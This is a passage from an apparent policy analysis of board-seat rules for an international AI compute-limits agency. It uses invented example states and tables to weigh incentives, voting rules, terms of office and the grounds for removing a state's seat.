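### What happens when states change course

Now suppose Elm gives up its limit and expands from 300,000 chips to a million, and Birch then accepts a limit of 20,000 chips per training run. The last row of the table shows a combined rule, under which every reserved seat requires a verified limit and at least 200,000 chips in the baseline year. Two seats go to the states with the lowest limits, and two go to the remaining states with the most chips in the baseline year.

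| Rule | Reserved seats at the start | After Elm expands | After Birch also accepts a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm |
| Capability under limits, without a minimum | Cedar, Dogwood, Elm, Fir | Cedar, Dogwood, Fir; one by election | Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Fir |
| Separate restraint class | Alder, Birch, Dogwood, Elm | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | Alder, Birch, Dogwood, Elm |
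| Contributions to verification | Alder, Cedar, Elm, Fir | Alder, Cedar, Elm, Fir | Alder, Cedar, Elm, Fir |
| Combined rule | Cedar, Dogwood, Elm; one by election | Cedar, Dogwood; two by election | Birch, Cedar, Dogwood; one by election |

Elm gains a seat by expanding under the capability rule, and Birch gains nothing by accepting a limit. The contribution rule ignores both changes.

The separate restraint class has a less obvious problem. Elm loses its seat when it gives up its limit, as it should. But when Birch accepts a limit, it moves to the restraint class, and its capability seat goes to Elm, which is now the next largest state because it expanded. Birch has the same vote as before, and Cedar, which kept to its limit throughout, loses the seat it had just gained.

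The combined rule avoids this because a state must accept a limit to hold any reserved seat. Under this rule, Birch gains a seat and Elm loses one. The plain requirement for limits has the same effect on those two states but also gives Fir a seat. The combined rule comes closest to rewarding restraint, at least in this example.

Its great weakness is that Alder never gets a reserved seat, even though it has more chips than the other five states combined. Alder could still stand for one of the 16 elected seats, but it might prefer to stay out of the agency.

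### A double majority to bring in the leaders

A double majority like the Multilateral Fund's could make the combined rule more acceptable to Alder. An AI agency could require a majority of the whole board and a majority of its most capable members before tightening the common limit.

Suppose Alder and Elm also accept limits, and all five capable states get onto the board, some by election. The board would then need 11 of its 20 votes to tighten the limit, including at least three from the capable states. The other 15 members could not tighten it alone, and neither could the five capable states, which would need six more votes.

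Birch, Cedar and Dogwood could still outvote Alder, so Alder might demand a full veto, as the United States and China would have under Scher and colleagues' draft. A smaller concession would be to let each state veto any tightening of its own limit. But the most powerful states' limits could then become too loose as algorithms improved.

Neither protection should apply to inspections. If a majority of the capable states had to approve each inspection, they could shield one another. A state that had accepted a limit could refuse a stricter one, but it could not stop the agency from checking whether it was complying with the limit it had accepted.

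### When would a seat persuade a state to join?

A government has a reason to accept a limit if

S + B > C

where S is the value of the seat, B is the value of the other benefits of joining, and C is the value of the capability that it gives up. The other benefits include the safety that comes from other states' limits. They could also include access to AI systems and trade. The seat changes the decision only if C is greater than B but less than B + S. In other words, the state must be close to joining anyway.

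The next table applies this condition to the six states before any of them has accepted a limit. The values are invented, and a seat is worth 4 to each state.

| State | Other benefits (B) | Capability given up (C) | Joins without a seat? | Joins with a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 100 | No | No |
| Birch | 40 | 70 | No | No |
| Cedar | 30 | 33 | No | Yes |
| Dogwood | 25 | 22 | Yes | Yes |
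| Elm | 20 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Fir | 10 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The offer of a seat changes only Cedar's decision. Dogwood, Elm and Fir would join anyway, and no plausible seat would make up for what Alder and Birch would lose. Doubling the other benefits would bring in Birch, which would then get 80 for giving up 70, but Alder would still refuse.

Saving seats for reluctant states like Cedar would give Dogwood and Elm a reason to feign reluctance, and the states most willing to accept limits would get the least recognition. Published rules that apply to everyone avoid this problem, though they waste some seats on states that would have joined anyway.

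Reserving more seats can make each one a weaker incentive. Suppose 1 of the seat's 4 points comes from the vote and 3 from the rank of being one of only four holders. If the agency converts four elected seats into reserved ones, making eight, the vote is still worth 1, but the rank might fall to 1.5. The seat is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 Cedar needs, so Cedar stays out. The extra seats might still be worthwhile if more states joined because of them than stayed out. The effect may be weaker in practice, since the IAEA's designated states have mostly supported adding more designated seats.

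The leading states' decision depends much more on how they expect an AI race to end. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning could be better off in a treaty, depending on how much it values winning and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

In a simplified version of their argument, the leader's choice is sensitive to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that a treaty is worth 1 to the leader, winning the race is worth 2, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. Suppose also that the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.96, so the leader does slightly better by joining the treaty. If the chance is 30 per cent, racing is worth 1.12, and the leader does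 better by staying out, even if joining would also bring a seat worth 0.05.

Aarne and Petrie add that the weaker side could offer the leader concessions to make the treaty more attractive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and predicts that the incentives to sign will depend heavily on the size of that lead. If the lead shrank, the United States would have less to give up by signing.

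States behind the frontier may care more about access to AI than about a board seat. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) discusses sharing AI technology with states that join. It also describes a proposal under which members would restrict trade in AI products with states that an international body had not certified as meeting its standards. Access to technology and trade is likely to persuade more governments than a seat would. A seat would mainly help persuade the few still undecided, and give states that accepted limits some say over how the agency applied them.

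### Terms of office and review dates

The terms below are proposals that follow from this analysis, and governments would have to negotiate the exact numbers.

States could hold reserved seats for three-year terms, renewable as long as they qualified. A year is too short to reward a lasting commitment, while a permanent seat would give a state no reason to keep its limit. The agency would publish each state's chip count, limit and eligibility before every selection so other governments could check the result.

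The agency should review the technical limits every year, since algorithms and chips change quickly. It could list the limits in an annex that the board can amend without asking every member to ratify the change. Any double majority or veto over limits would apply to these amendments.

The formula for seats could last nine years, or three full terms. If members then failed to agree on a new formula, the reserved seats would become elected seats. The agency would still have a lawful board, and the states with reserved seats would have a reason to negotiate, which the IAEA's designated states lack. Leading states might reject an expiry date, but they would be more likely to accept one if their protection against tighter limits outlasted the formula.

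### Grounds for losing a seat

To limit political removals, the treaty could allow a state to lose its reserved seat between selections only if the state

- exceeded its verified limit,
- withdrew from that limit,
- blocked an inspection, or
- failed to explain a discrepancy in its chip count within 90 days.

A single alarm should never be enough to count against a state. For the best disguise they tested, Kimpson and colleagues allowed one false alarm per 1,000 day-long observations. The IAEA inspects more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). If an AI agency had meters at that many sites, the same rate would produce more than one false alarm a day. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection, and the state should have a chance to explain it.

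A panel of independent experts would then decide whether the state had broken one of the four rules. Its decision would take effect unless two thirds of the board voted to reverse it, and the state concerned would have no vote. The board could not remove a state without such a finding. This would make it harder for a hostile majority to invent a violation or for a state's allies to cover one up. Governments would still compete to appoint sympathetic experts, so it might help to choose the panel by lot from a long list that members had approved in advance.

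A state that lost its seat should know how to regain it. The treaty could make it eligible again after inspectors had confirmed a year of full compliance. South Africa had no such conditions to meet after it lost its seat on the IAEA Board in 1977.

The state would remain a member of the agency and keep all its obligations, as at the OPCW. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, too, a party "shall not be deprived of its membership", according to the text Justice Canada publishes.

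These protections would also apply to governments that most other members condemned. A state that invaded its neighbour but complied with its AI limits would keep its reserved seat, and governments that wanted to punish it would have to use sanctions or act through other organisations. Some governments might refuse to join an agency on those terms. But if the treaty let a majority remove a state for any serious misconduct, a government considering a limit on its most valuable technology could not be sure of keeping the seat it got in return.
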